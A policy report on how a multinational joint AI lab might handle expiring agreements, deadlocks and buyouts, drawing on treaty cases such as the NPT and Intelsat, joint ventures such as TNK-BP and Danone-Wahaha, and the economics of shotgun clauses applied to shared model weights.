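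When the conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened in New York in April 1995, the treaty had 178 parties, so a majority of 90 could decide on the extension. Canada collected more than 100 signatures for indefinite extension before any vote. Indonesia and ten other countries proposed repeated 25-year periods, each starting unless a majority decided otherwise. This reverse vote would have kept regular reviews with little risk of accidental expiry.

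The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a vote that would leave a resentful minority, so he negotiated a package with a smaller group of delegations. Supporters of a permanent treaty accepted stronger reviews every five years and a list of disarmament goals, including a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Arab governments objected that Israel had nuclear weapons and remained outside the treaty, so the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of such weapons. On 11 May the conference adopted all of this without a vote. The extension decision noted that a majority for indefinite extension existed.

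Governments that disliked making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent could win concessions by agreeing to it, but they could not threaten to end the treaty. Many of them have since regretted the bargain. The nuclear test ban has never entered into force, the Middle Eastern zone free of nuclear weapons does not exist, and these governments can't use another extension decision to press for either. Review conferences in 2005, 2015 and 2022 failed to agree on a final document, and the treaty remained in force each time.

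A joint lab with at least three members could copy Article X(2). In a lab with two equal members, either could block a decision, so the founders would have to specify which terms apply until one is made.

### One space station, two end dates

The International Space Station's founding agreement sets no closing date, and each partner decides separately how long to take part. In 2022 the US Congress authorised NASA to operate the station until 2030, and Europe, Japan and Canada committed to the same year. Russia's space chief said in July 2022 that Russia would leave after 2024, but in April 2023 Russia confirmed that it would stay until 2028.

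The different dates are awkward because the partners built the station's Russian and American sides to depend on each other. Engines on the Russian side provide much of the thrust that raises the station's slowly decaying orbit and turns it when the American gyroscopes reach their limit. The American side supplies the Russian modules with much of their electricity. If Russia left in 2028, its partners would have to replace those engines, persuade Russia to keep running them or close the station early. American cargo ships have raised the orbit before, and NASA has hired SpaceX to build a vehicle that will push the station safely into the ocean. As the Americans become able to do more of Russia's work, Russia can demand less for staying two more years.

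The space station agreement lets a partner withdraw on one year's notice, which is a short time to replace part of the station. A joint AI lab would face a similar problem if one country supplied the chips and another the electricity. The lab would in effect end when the commitment of any member the others couldn't replace ran out, even if the agreement set a later date. The founders could require each member to renew its commitment several years before it expired, which would leave time to negotiate or build a substitute.

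### The monitoring mission in Ukraine

The OSCE set up its monitoring mission in Ukraine in March 2014, after Russia seized Crimea. By early 2022 the mission had 1,291 members. In the previous year it had carried out nearly 18,000 patrols and arranged almost 400 local ceasefires so that workers could repair water, gas and electricity lines. But its mandate needed regular renewal by consensus, and Russia blocked the renewal on 31 March 2022, five weeks after the full-scale invasion, according to the OSCE's *Chairman-in-Office and Secretary General expressed regret that no consensus reached on extension* (2022).

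The mission kept its administrative status for four weeks, which let it look after its staff and property while diplomats tried to renew the mandate. They failed, and on 28 April the OSCE (2022) announced that it would close the mission.

Russia also used its veto to block the OSCE's budget that year, but old budget levels stayed in force by default and the human rights office Russia disliked survived. The monitoring mission had no such default and closed within weeks. The comparison isn't perfect, because the invasion had already forced the OSCE to evacuate international staff, and monitors could have done little at the front anyway. In peacetime, the closure would have done more harm. In November 2022 the OSCE began a smaller programme in Ukraine with money from willing donors, which avoided the need for consensus on a new mandate.

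A joint AI lab would need a similar grace period after its mandate ended, with enough money to keep its guards and monitoring staff working.

### Reversing the vote on Russia's money

After Russia invaded Ukraine, EU governments used sanctions to block about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, most of it held by Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels. The sanctions would lapse every six months unless all 27 governments renewed them. In January 2025 Hungary threatened to refuse, and agreed only after the European Commission issued a statement on protecting energy supplies.

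The renewals became riskier once the EU considered lending Ukraine money against Russia's frozen assets. If one government had later refused to renew the sanctions, Russia could have reclaimed its money while the EU still had to repay the loan. On 12 December 2025 the EU adopted a separate ban on returning the assets under Article 122 of the EU treaty, which allows emergency measures against serious economic difficulties. These measures need only a qualified majority, normally 55 per cent of governments representing 65 per cent of the population. The ban does not have to be renewed every six months, so a single government can no longer release the money by refusing to renew, and releasing it now requires a majority.

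Hungary and Slovakia opposed the change, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called it unlawful. The change protected the hold on the assets but didn't settle what to do with them. A week later, EU leaders couldn't agree to use them for the loan and decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead.

Members of a joint lab could do something similar only if their founding agreement let them bypass the unanimity rule. But a government may accept a temporary restriction because it expects to be able to veto each renewal. If the others can later make the restriction open-ended by majority vote, that government has less reason to believe the next promise that something is temporary, and the sunset clause no longer makes joining easier.

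### Intelsat's eight years of interim terms

Intelsat's founders agreed to start on temporary terms and negotiate permanent ones later. Under the interim agreement of August 1964, the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the promise of new negotiations as a concession made to get a quick agreement that favoured the United States. Everyone expected the later terms to favour it less.

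The agreement's goal was to have permanent terms in force by 1 January 1970. The United States opened the first conference on time, in February 1969, but the delegates needed two more. Japan and Australia offered a compromise in 1970, a working group turned it into a draft, and governments agreed on the text in May 1971. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973, after two thirds of the members had signed.

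Intelsat's 1964 interim agreement provided that it would remain in force until the definitive arrangements replaced it, so the interim terms continued and the missed target had no legal effect. Intelsat kept launching satellites and covered the whole world by 1969. The United States benefited from the delay because it kept its voting majority and COMSAT kept its management role for three more years.

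Even so, the United States eventually made large concessions. The definitive terms capped its share of the votes at 40 per cent and ended COMSAT's management after a transition lasting until 1979. It accepted these terms because it had promised to renegotiate, wanted a single worldwide system for political reasons, and needed other countries to allow ground stations on their territory. Without those incentives, it could have prolonged the talks for much longer, since the other members could not have forced the concessions by letting the agreement expire.

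| Case | Default at expiry | Who gained from it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, 2026 | Limits end | Whoever wanted freedom to build more weapons | No treaty; Russia promises to keep the limits if the United States does |
| NPT, 1995 | No expiry stated; a majority chooses the length of the extension | Supporters of a permanent treaty | Indefinite extension without a vote |
| Space station | Each partner's commitment ends separately | Any partner the others cannot replace | Russia committed to 2028, the others to 2030 |
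| OSCE mission, 2022 | Mandate ends | Russia | Mission closed |
| EU hold on Russian assets, before December 2025 | Hold ends unless all 27 governments renew it | Any government willing to refuse | Renewed each time, once after a Hungarian threat |
| The same hold, since then | Hold continues until a majority ends it | Governments that want to keep the assets blocked | Assets still blocked; no agreement to lend against them |
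| Intelsat, 1964–73 | Interim terms continue | The United States | Definitive terms three years after the target date |

### When would "Intelsat for AGI" get its permanent terms?

Forethought's plan for a joint lab copies Intelsat's sequence of interim terms followed by definitive ones. The deadline for agreeing on the definitive terms is 2045 or five years after AGI, whichever comes first. The members might not agree that AGI has arrived. Anyone could check when satellites reached global coverage, but people already disagree about which systems count as AGI. A government that benefited from the interim terms could keep the five-year period from starting by insisting that the latest model was not AGI. To avoid this, the founders could have an independent panel decide whether AGI has arrived, or they could use a fixed calendar date.

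If the deadline passes without a deal and the interim terms continue, as they did at Intelsat, the United States keeps its majority and has little reason to hurry. Forethought points out that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, which should give them some influence. But much of that dependence is on things needed to build the system, such as specialised equipment and skilled people. Once the lab has a very capable model, the United States may need its allies less, and they would then be negotiating the permanent terms from a weaker position.

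If the terms lapsed instead, the Americans would lose their legal right to run the lab, and the allies would lose theirs to a share in it. The weights would still be encrypted, so six of the nine founders would have to agree to unlock them. If they didn't, expiry would lead to a freeze, unless someone had kept an unencrypted copy.

A clause like the NPT's would keep the agreement from ending by accident, because the founders would have to choose between two sets of terms. One option could be the interim agreement with the American share cut to 40 per cent, the cap that Intelsat adopted. Under that option, the United States could no longer decide ordinary questions alone, but it could still block major ones, because those need two thirds of the vote and the others would hold only 60 per cent. The founders would also have to settle the voting rules for this choice. If they counted votes under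 the interim shares and required a simple majority, the United States could pick the option it preferred.

The founders could also penalise the member that benefits from delay, for example by reducing the American share by two percentage points for every year after the deadline. The first cut would take that share from 52 to 50 per cent, and the United States could no longer decide ordinary questions alone. However, the allies would then gain from waiting, and might stall until the share reached whatever floor the founders had set. A floor of 40 per cent would probably become the permanent share, because any change would leave one side or the other worse off. The founders would in effect have chosen the permanent terms at the start, when an interim agreement was supposed to let them postpone that argument.

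## How have deadlocked corporate joint ventures ended?

Corporate joint ventures are businesses that two or more companies own together. They end in ways that treaties don't, because a company that is tired of its partners can usually sell its shares, whereas a government can't sell its seat in the OSCE. There are also enough joint ventures for researchers to count how they have ended.

### The standard deadlock clause

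The owners' contract lists "reserved matters", the decisions that need both owners' consent. These usually include the annual budget, large investments, admitting new owners and changes to the contract. A typical clause sets out five steps to follow if the owners can't agree on one of these matters.

1. The board fails to decide. In a sample clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Deadlock Clause in Contracts*, this has to happen at three meetings in a row. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran mentions a missed deadline for the budget as another trigger.
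2. One owner sends a deadlock notice.
3. The chief executives of the two parent companies try to settle the question. Lawyers call this a "gin and tonic" clause, according to Mondaq. The hope is that senior people who took no part in the quarrel will be more pragmatic.
4. A cooling-off period gives the owners a last chance to agree. Under the contract in the English case *Gaetano Ltd v Obertor Ltd*, an owner has to give warning that it intends to use the exit procedure.
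5. One owner buys the other out, at a price that the contract tells them how to set. Alternatively, an agent looks for an outside buyer, or the owners wind the business up by selling its assets, paying its debts and dividing what is left.

In the meantime, managers keep serving customers, paying wages and carrying out existing contracts. Reserved matters stay undecided, so the business continues but can't change much.

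The law firm Charltons argues that a severe last step in a deadlock procedure encourages owners to settle early. The US Congress hoped the sequester would work the same way. In both cases, the threat can fail if one side does not fear it. An owner with enough cash to buy out its partner, for example, may want to reach the last step.

Many real contracts lack most of this procedure. For Ankura's *Who's in Charge?* (2020), consultants reviewed 30 agreements between equal owners.

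| Provision for a deadlock | Share of agreements |
|---|---|
| Referral to more senior people | 80% |
| Binding arbitration | 57% |
| Last year's budget carries over | 30% |
| Buyout or dissolution | 27% |
| Mediation | 17% |

Nearly three quarters of these contracts therefore offered no exit from a lasting deadlock. Ankura sells advice on such contracts, so it has a reason to find fault with them, but it is easy to check whether a clause is missing.

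Ankura also describes an aerospace and defence company whose equal owners disagreed about its scope. They created a post for an independent director, a corporate umpire who could vote only on whether an opportunity fell within that scope.

### TNK-BP, 2003 to 2013

On 29 August 2003 BP and a group of Russian investors known as AAR merged their Russian and Ukrainian oil businesses into a new company, TNK-BP. BP (2003) announced that each side owned half and appointed five of the ten directors. AAR supplied the chairman, Mikhail Fridman, and BP supplied the chief executive, Robert Dudley. Over the next five years TNK-BP paid more than $20 billion in dividends.

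AAR wanted TNK-BP to invest abroad, in countries such as Iraq and Turkey. BP blocked this because it saw no value in a company it half owned competing with its own projects, according to *TNK-BP saga raises questions about BP's handling of political risk*. AAR replied that TNK-BP was an independent company and accused Dudley of running it for BP's benefit.

The conflict became public in the spring of 2008. In March, Russian security officers searched the Moscow offices of both companies, and 148 specialists on loan from BP had to stop work because of questions about their visas. Tax and labour inspectors also investigated. The Moscow Times reported that AAR went to court to remove Dudley and wanted arbitrators to annul the agreement under which BP lent its staff. BP blocked a $1.8 billion dividend. Dudley lost his work visa and left Russia on 24 July, according to Stanford Graduate School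 of Business' *TNK-BP (B)*. He then ran the company from Britain.

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *TNK-BP (A)* notes that it remained unclear how far AAR and the Russian government were working together. AAR's chief executive said the dispute was about mismanagement, not politics. Either way, the visa problems hurt only BP's side, because AAR's managers didn't need visas.

The fight did little visible harm to the business. TNK-BP made a record $4.7 billion in the first half of 2008, up from $2.1 billion a year earlier, according to BP (2008). Record oil prices explain much of the increase, but production had also risen for four quarters in a row.

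The owners outlined a settlement on 4 September and completed it in January 2009. Dudley resigned. BP could still nominate the chief executive, who now had to speak Russian and have substantial experience of working in Russia. Each side gave up one board seat, and three independent directors joined, including the former German chancellor Gerhard Schröder. But large acquisitions and projects outside the business plan still needed the board's unanimous approval (BP 2009), so the original disagreement about expanding abroad could deadlock the new board just as easily.

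In January 2011 BP agreed a $16 billion share swap and Arctic exploration deal with Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. AAR objected that BP had promised to invest in Russia mainly through TNK-BP (Oliphant, *AAR Takes BP Back to Court*, 2011). An English court froze the deal, and on 24 March an arbitration tribunal ruled that it broke the shareholder agreement, according to *Arbitration Panel Blocks BP-Rosneft Deal* (2011) by Skadden, AAR's lawyers. The deal collapsed in May. By the end of August, ExxonMobil had taken BP's place in the Arctic (Karadelis, *ExxonMobil succeeds BP to Russian Arctic deal*, 2011).

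This arbitration took about ten weeks, while disputes between states have taken years. BP obeyed the ruling. As a company with its headquarters in London, it would have found an English injunction hard to ignore. The contract worked well here for the Russian side, whose partner had assets within a court's reach.

Two of the three independent directors, Schröder and the British businessman James Leng, stepped down in December 2011 after less than three years. Interfax (2011) reported that they were unwilling to take responsibility for the decisions the dispute would force on them. The board's quorum was eleven directors, including all three independents, according to The Moscow Times' *TNK-BP Board Meeting Off* (2012), so the board could no longer hold a valid meeting after they left. Founders of a joint lab who add neutral members to break ties should make sure that the board can still act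 without them.

BP and AAR had each received $3.75 billion in dividends in 2011, but in May 2012 the board had to postpone a payment because it had no quorum, according to The Moscow Times (2012). In July AAR opposed a further $1 billion dividend, arguing that the company should keep the money while its governance was strained. Amos (2012) reported that AAR and Rosneft were by then both bidding for BP's half.

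Rosneft bought both halves on 21 March 2013. It paid AAR $27.73 billion in cash, Rosneft (2013) announced. BP received $16.65 billion in cash and 12.84 per cent of Rosneft's shares. On the same day BP bought another 5.66 per cent of Rosneft from the Russian state for $4.87 billion, according to Rosneft. At that price, the first block of shares was worth

12.84 × 4.87 / 5.66 ≈ $11.05 billion,

which brings BP's total to $27.70 billion. The two owners therefore got almost the same price. BP had invested about $8 billion in 2003, so it made a large profit despite five years of intermittent deadlock. But it took two fifths of the price in shares of a company controlled by the Russian state, and it wrote off its Rosneft stake after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

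### Danone and Wahaha

The French food company Danone couldn't control its joint ventures with Wahaha, a Chinese drinks maker, even though it had a majority, unlike BP and AAR, which had equal votes. Danone began working with Wahaha in 1996 and came to hold 51 per cent of 39 joint ventures. Wahaha's founder, Zong Qinghou, ran the ventures.

Zong also set up companies outside the partnership that made Wahaha-branded drinks, with their own production and distribution network. Danone called this a breach of contract. FoodBev reported that Zong agreed in 2006 to sell Danone a majority of these companies for almost €400 million. He pulled out in 2007, calling the plan a hostile takeover that undervalued the business at 4 billion yuan, according to NutraIngredients' *Danone splits from Wahaha; not talking to Mead* (2009). Many staff and distributors publicly sided with Zong, so Danone could not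 easily have replaced him.

Danone began arbitration in Stockholm in 2007. SHINE's *Danone, Wahaha split* counted at least 25 lawsuits and arbitrations in five countries. In November 2007 Danone obtained a freeze on the assets of offshore companies linked to Wahaha. The next month it lost the most important Chinese case, when arbitrators in Wahaha's home city of Hangzhou decided that the Wahaha trademark had never passed to the joint venture. Wahaha later claimed 21 wins and no defeats, though FoodBev reported that Danone had been winning outside China. The French and Chinese presidents both urged the companies to resume talks, according to IMD's *Danone & Wahaha*.

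On 30 September 2009 Danone agreed to sell its 51 per cent to its Chinese partners. Neither company disclosed the price, but China Daily's *Danone, Wahaha reach a settlement in beverage dispute* (2009) cites a Chinese magazine's figure of €300 million ($438 million). That is about a sixth of the $2.6 billion that Wahaha's lawyers said Danone had demanded, though the comparison may exaggerate Danone's loss because those lawyers represented its opponent. Danone had already agreed to drop its claims when, on the day of the settlement, the Stockholm tribunal found that Wahaha had broken its non-competition and confidentiality agreements, according to China Briefing's *Swedish Arbitration Court Rules in Favor of Danone*.

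BP probably did better than Danone because two bidders wanted its half and neither could control TNK-BP without it. Danone had only one realistic buyer, Zong, who already had the factories, the sales network and, after the Hangzhou ruling, the brand. A government leaving a joint AI lab would be in Danone's position if its partners already held the chips, the weights and the engineers' loyalty.

### A court sells TransPerfect

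A domestic court can end a deadlock even if the owners never agreed on how to resolve it. TransPerfect, a translation company with over 3,500 employees, belonged half to Elizabeth Elting and half to Philip Shawe and his mother. Elting and Shawe, who had founded it while they were a couple, were its only directors. By 2014 they were blocking each other's decisions on acquisitions, hiring, pay and offices. That May, Elting asked a court in Delaware, where the parent company was registered, to sell the business.

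Delaware law lets a court appoint a custodian if shareholders can't agree on new directors, or if a divided board threatens the company with irreparable harm. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe v. Elting* (2017) describes three options that the trial judge considered. He could do nothing, but he thought the founders' feud was damaging the company. He could appoint a third director to break ties, but the founders were fairly young, and the court might have had to supervise them for decades. The third option was to sell the company, which he ordered in August 2015.

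TransPerfect was profitable throughout, but it had made no acquisitions since 2013. Acquisitions had generally accounted for 16.5 to 20 per cent of its annual revenue. As at TNK-BP, the existing business carried on while decisions about growth stopped.

TransPerfect's custodian contacted about 97 possible bidders and had authority to sign a sale agreement on behalf of both founders, Shawe and Elting, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018). Shawe, who had opposed the sale from the start, won the auction, and Elting objected to the result even though she had requested the sale. The court approved the deal in February 2018, three years and nine months after her petition, and she was due to receive about $287 million after tax. TransPerfect reported that the sale was worth $770 million in total.

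No court can appoint someone to sell a data centre on a government's behalf. The International Court of Justice lacks that power, and it hears only cases that both sides have consented to. International organisations are usually immune from national courts, but this protection has limits, since a Brazilian judge froze some of Itaipu's money.

The founders could set up the lab as an ordinary company, which would be similar to Bostrom's proposal. A court in the country of registration could then appoint a custodian. But if the lab was also located in that country, the other members might not trust its judges to run a fair auction, and its government could still forbid a sale on security grounds.

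### How joint ventures usually end

These three disputes became famous because they were large and bitter. When two chief executives settle a deadlock quietly, outsiders don't hear about it, so the famous cases can't show how often deadlock leads to a forced exit. There are broader figures on how joint ventures end, whatever the reason.

Pyle's *How Long Do Joint Ventures Last?* (2022) puts the median lifespan at ten years in Ankura's sample of 537 sizeable ventures. About 65 per cent end when one partner buys the other out, and most of the rest end in dissolution, a sale to an outsider or a stock market listing, according to Ankura's *Joint Venture Exits* (2022).

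*The Instability of Joint Ventures* (Mata and Portugal, 2010) followed 2,234 joint ventures that Portuguese and foreign owners formed from 1983 to 1999. After three years, 48 per cent were still joint ventures, and after ten years, 16 per cent were. Most were small, with a typical workforce of about 14, which may be why they were much shorter-lived than Ankura's. Partners with larger initial shares were more likely to take over the whole firm.

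The risk of closure and the chance of a takeover by the foreign partner both fell at first, then started to rise after five or six years. Mata and Portugal suggest this is because partners learn what they need from each other and then no longer need the venture. The rise is only marginally significant in some of their estimates, but the explanation would fit a joint AI lab well, because every member's engineers would learn how to train the next model.

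Park and Russo's *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (1996) found that electronics joint ventures were significantly less likely to survive if the partners competed outside them. Most governments able to contribute much to a joint AI lab would have AI companies of their own.

None of these studies separates ventures that deadlocked from those that finished their work or whose owners changed their plans. But they suggest that large ventures usually end in a buyout and that many small ones close. A joint AI lab would be large, but its members might refuse to sell their share of a strategic technology at any price.

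### If one member hosts the data centres

In both TNK-BP and Wahaha, the local partner had advantages that didn't come from the contract. Local managers and staff could keep the business running without the foreign owner, and local authorities decided who could work there or who owned the brand. Two cases aren't enough to conclude that local partners generally win, and in Portugal the foreign partner's chance of taking over rose with time, while the Portuguese partner's stayed about the same.

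But a government that hosts a joint AI lab would have much more power than AAR or Zong, because it issues visas itself, grants security clearances, regulates the electricity supply and commands the police. Suppose A hosts the lab and, during a dispute over training, stops renewing the visas of B's engineers. After a few months, only A's people would know how to run the newest systems, and B's veto would work only if A chose to respect it, even though A hadn't cast a vote or broken a rule about training.

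The founding treaty could guarantee entry to every member's staff. The United States gave the UN a similar guarantee for people with business at UN headquarters in New York, but in 1988 it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva so that he could speak. The debate needed only a large hall, but a lab can't move 100,000 chips and their power supply in a few weeks.

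Spreading the chips across several countries would protect the other members better. Suppose a training run takes four months on all the lab's chips, and the work divides evenly between sites. If A hosts 80 per cent of the chips and seizes them, it can do the same run alone in five months, but with 40 per cent it would need ten. However, training one model across distant sites is harder and needs fast connections between them, so runs would probably be slower or more expensive.

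The partners could also require the host to keep a large deposit abroad, like the account from which Iran paid American claimants, and let the others take it if the host shut out their staff. BP obeyed the ruling on Rosneft partly because it had so much to lose in London. A deposit might deter a smaller host, but the United States or China could decide that sole control of a leading model was worth more than any deposit they had agreed to make.

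The host would have another advantage in a long dispute. TNK-BP, Wahaha and TransPerfect all had paying customers, so nobody had to settle just to meet the payroll. A lab funded only by its members would run out of money if they stopped contributing, and the host would be best placed to hire the engineers and keep the machines running.

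## Could one owner of a joint AI model buy out the other?

Large corporate joint ventures usually end with one partner buying out the other. Deadlocked partners may also disagree on a price, so some contracts include a buy-sell clause, which lets one owner force a sale and specifies how to set the price. These clauses are based on the assumption that a seller no longer has what it sold. That is true of a half share in an oil company, but a government that sold its half of an AI model might still have a copy of the weights.

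### How the clauses set a price

Under a shotgun clause, which lawyers also call a Texas shootout or Russian roulette, one owner names a price for a half share, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* (Brooks, Landeo and Spier, 2009) quotes one contract that gives the second owner 30 days to choose. The idea is the same as letting one child cut a cake and another pick the slice, since an owner who names too low a price may have to sell at it.

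Suppose A and B each own half of a model. Sole ownership would be worth 100 to A and 60 to B. If A names a price *p*, B can sell and receive *p*, or buy and be left with 60 − *p*. B sells when

*p* ≥ 60 − *p*,

which means at any price of 30 or more. If A knows this, it names 30, gets the model and comes out 70 ahead. If B names the price instead, and knows A's valuation, it asks for 50, the most at which A would rather buy than sell. Each owner therefore gains 20 by being the one to name the price, and has a reason to trigger the clause before the other does.

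Now suppose B can raise only 20. If A names a price of 21, B would like to buy, because half of a model worth 60 to it would cost only 21. But B doesn't have the money, so it has to sell its own half for 21, when it would otherwise have accepted no less than 30.

The owners can also submit sealed bids for the whole model. The contract sets a price for the model between the two bids, and the higher bidder pays half that price for the other's half. Suppose the price is the average of the bids, and each owner knows only that the other's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A formula in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) implies that each should bid two thirds of its own valuation plus 16.7. If A values the model at 100 and B values it at 60, A bids 83.3 and B bids 56.7. The average is 70, so A pays 35 for B's half.

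| Procedure | Price of B's half | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shotgun, A names the price and knows B's valuation | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Shotgun, B names the price and knows A's valuation | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shotgun, A names the price and B can raise only 20 | Just over 20 | Almost 80 | Just over 20 |
| Sealed bids, neither knows the other's valuation | 35 | 65 | 35 |

Put and call options avoid the guessing. A put option lets an owner make its partner buy its share, and a call option lets an owner make its partner sell. The contract states the price, gives a formula for it or names an independent valuer. But a price the founders agree on in the first year could be badly wrong by the third. Suppose the contract prices a half share at 40. If the model turns out to be worth 400, an owner with a call option can buy a share worth 200 for 40. If the model is obsolete, an owner with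 a put option can make its partner pay 40 for a worthless share.

### When does the right owner end up with the asset?

Cramton and colleagues worked out when a sale can give a shared asset to the owner who values it most, without any owner expecting to lose by taking part. In their model, each owner knows its own valuation but not the others', and the valuations come independently from the same distribution.

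If one party owns the whole asset, no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens. The owner knows it will be the seller and has a reason to exaggerate what the asset is worth to it, while the buyer has a reason to understate its value. An owner of half doesn't know whether it will buy or sell, and if it exaggerates, it may have to pay too much.

With two owners, and valuations equally likely to fall anywhere within a range, an efficient sale is possible if the larger owner's share *r* satisfies

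*r*² + (1 − *r*)² ≤ 2/3,

which allows *r* to be as high as 79 per cent. Reaching that limit takes an elaborate auction, with a payment to the larger owner before the bidding starts. In a simple sealed-bid auction the limit is 57.7 per cent, because the auction treats both owners as if they had equal shares, and a larger owner would refuse to take part. With nine owners, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 13 per cent. If ownership of "Intelsat for AGI" followed votes, the United States would hold 52 per cent, so a simple auction among the founders would be hopeless.

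The shotgun clause can give the model to the owner who values it less, even when the shares are equal. Suppose A values the model at 100 and knows only that B's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. A does best on average by naming a price of 37.5 for a half share. B will buy at that price if it values the whole model at more than 75, so there is a one in four chance that B gets the model even though A values it more. Averaged over all the valuations A might have, the model goes to the owner who values it less one time in eight. These mistakes mostly happen when the two valuations are close, so they lose only about 6 per cent of what a perfect procedure would gain over tossing a coin.

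McAfee (1992), in *Amicable divorce*, found that the owner who receives the offer has the advantage when valuations are private. If neither owner knows the other's valuation in the same example, the owner who names the price ends up with 27 on average and the owner who receives the offer ends up with 39. This reverses the result in the table, where the owner naming the price knew the other's valuation.

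People may also handle these procedures better than the theory predicts. Kittsteiner and colleagues ran an experiment in which subjects had to dissolve their partnership using either a shotgun clause or a sealed-bid auction. Brooks and colleagues report that both procedures were efficient.

### Why owners rarely use the clause

Outside laboratory experiments, owners usually have other ways to leave. In a 2007 survey by an American association of property investment trusts, all 33 respondents said their agreements contained shotgun clauses, and 82 per cent said the clauses were rarely or never used.

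Brooks and colleagues explain this with a simple case. Suppose a quarrel has made a business worthless under joint ownership, but either partner could run it alone and make it worth $2. Under the shotgun clause, the best price the first partner can name is $1, which leaves each of them with $1. An ordinary take-it-or-leave-it offer to buy the other half for a cent would get the first partner almost all of the $2. Partners therefore have a reason to make ordinary offers, using the threat of continued deadlock to get a better price.

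In the full model, only one partner knows what the business is worth, and a coin toss decides who makes the single offer. The partner who doesn't know the value never chooses a shotgun offer, and the partner who does know chooses one only when the value is in the middle of its range and the gain from separating is small.

They then tested this on human subjects with an asset that had two possible values. In one version both partners knew the value, in another only the partner receiving the final offer did, and in a third only the partner making it did. Subjects mostly avoided shotgun offers. Some negotiations failed even when both partners knew the value, but fewer than when only one did.

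An owner can also bypass a buy-sell clause. Carlsberg and the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle jointly owned a large beer company in Russia under an agreement with such a clause. Instead of using it, Carlsberg joined Heineken in 2007 to bid for all of Scottish & Newcastle. Scottish & Newcastle began arbitration, claiming the bid broke the agreement, but accepted the takeover in April 2008, before the tribunal was due to rule. A government could bypass a buy-sell clause for less money by hiring the joint lab's engineers.

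### What happens when one owner knows more

In a joint AI lab, the member that runs the data centre is likely to know first whether a new model is a breakthrough or a disappointment. Suppose this member, A, knows whether the model is worth 180 or 20 to whoever ends up with it, while the other owner, B, knows only that the two values are equally likely. If B names a price of 50 at which A can either buy B's half or sell its own, A buys when the model is worth 180 and sells when it is worth 20. B either receives 50 for a half worth 90, or pays 50 to own a whole model worth 20 and loses 30. B ends up with 10 on average, although its half is worth 50 on average, and no other price would give B more.

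The less informed owner is much safer if the other owner has to name the price. Whatever the price, the less informed owner can toss a coin between buying and selling and still get half the true value on average. The founders could therefore give the less informed members a right to make the lab's operator name a price. Most agreements don't say who has to name it, and Landeo and Spier (2013), in *Shotgun Mechanisms for Common-Value Partnerships*, found that this omission leads to unequal and inefficient outcomes, both in theory and in experiments.

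Assigning the role would not solve every information problem. Each government that co-owns an AI lab might know something that would change the others' valuations, such as a test result or a rival's progress. Moldovanu's *How to Dissolve a Partnership* surveys research on such cases and finds that unequal information becomes a major obstacle to an efficient sale. If instead each owner's valuation depends only on its own circumstances, the main obstacle is unequal shares.

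### What would the buyer of an AI model get?

If B can secretly keep a copy of the weights, A pays for sole control without getting it. In the first example, the model is worth 60 to B alone. If a copy would be worth 40 to B when A has one too, B gets *p* + 40 by selling and 60 − *p* by buying, provided that A deletes its copy. B now sells at any price of 10 or more, instead of 30 or more. If A would also keep a copy after selling, B gets only 40 − *p* by buying and would rather sell at any price above zero. Both governments then have the model whoever sells, so the price doesn't measure what the model is worth.

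A split encryption key, as in Forethought's plan, could make a real sale possible if the lab used one from the start. If unlocking the weights takes both A's and B's shares of the key, B can sell by giving its share to A. A can then unlock the weights, but B cannot, because it has never seen A's share. However, the chips need unencrypted weights to run the model, so the data centre's host may already have had chances to copy them.

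B's engineers would also take their knowledge home. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in computing needs. At that rate, B could match the model two years later with a ninth of the original computing. Corporate buyers often make the seller promise not to compete, though such a promise didn't stop Wahaha's founder from competing. If B's government made the same promise, it would be giving up frontier AI training, and A would need a way to inspect B's data centres.

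Few governments could afford to buy out the other owner. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 per cent in the company at about $135 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Half of a lab worth that much would cost $250 billion, more than most governments collect in taxes in a year. If the owners were the United States and the Netherlands, the United States would know roughly how much the Netherlands could borrow and could name a price just above that.

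The law could prevent an owner from buying, just as a lack of money could. If A forbids foreigners to own the lab or export its weights, B can only sell, and A can offer very little. Even an ally might be barred from buying. In January 2025 President Biden blocked a Japanese company, Nippon Steel, from buying U.S. Steel on national security grounds, although President Trump later allowed the purchase under conditions that gave the American government a say in the company. The founders could exempt a buyout from such laws in advance, but a later government might not honour the exemption.

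A sale can be efficient for the owners but not for the world as a whole. A may value the model at 100 partly because sole control would give it power over countries outside the sale. If those countries would lose 70 under A's control and 10 under B's, the world as a whole gains 30 when A has the model and 50 when B has it, yet every procedure in the table gives it to A. The dissolution models also assume that joint ownership is no longer useful, but governments might have set up the lab precisely so that none of them would control the model alone.

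### Four ways to divide a model

The members can separate without selling the model. Each could take a copy, or they could leave the model with one member and license it to the other, give it to a trustee, or destroy it. The table assumes a lab with two members, neither of which has its own frontier programme.

| Arrangement | What the members need to verify | Frontier developers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
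| Each keeps a copy | Both copies are complete and identical | Two, if both have enough chips |
| One keeps the model and licenses it | The licensee gets the agreed version and doesn't use it to build a rival | One, or two if the licence includes the weights and the right to train |
| A trustee holds it | Nobody else has a usable copy | None at first, but either member could start again |
| They destroy it | No copy survives anywhere | None at first, but either member could start again |

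Separate copies are the easiest to check. Each side can compute a cryptographic hash of its file, a short string that changes if any weight changes, and the two sides can compare the hashes. Matching hashes don't show that the file is the lab's best model, so the members would also need a complete list of checkpoints. The drawback of separate copies is that each government can develop the model further without consulting the other, and thieves have two places to steal it from.

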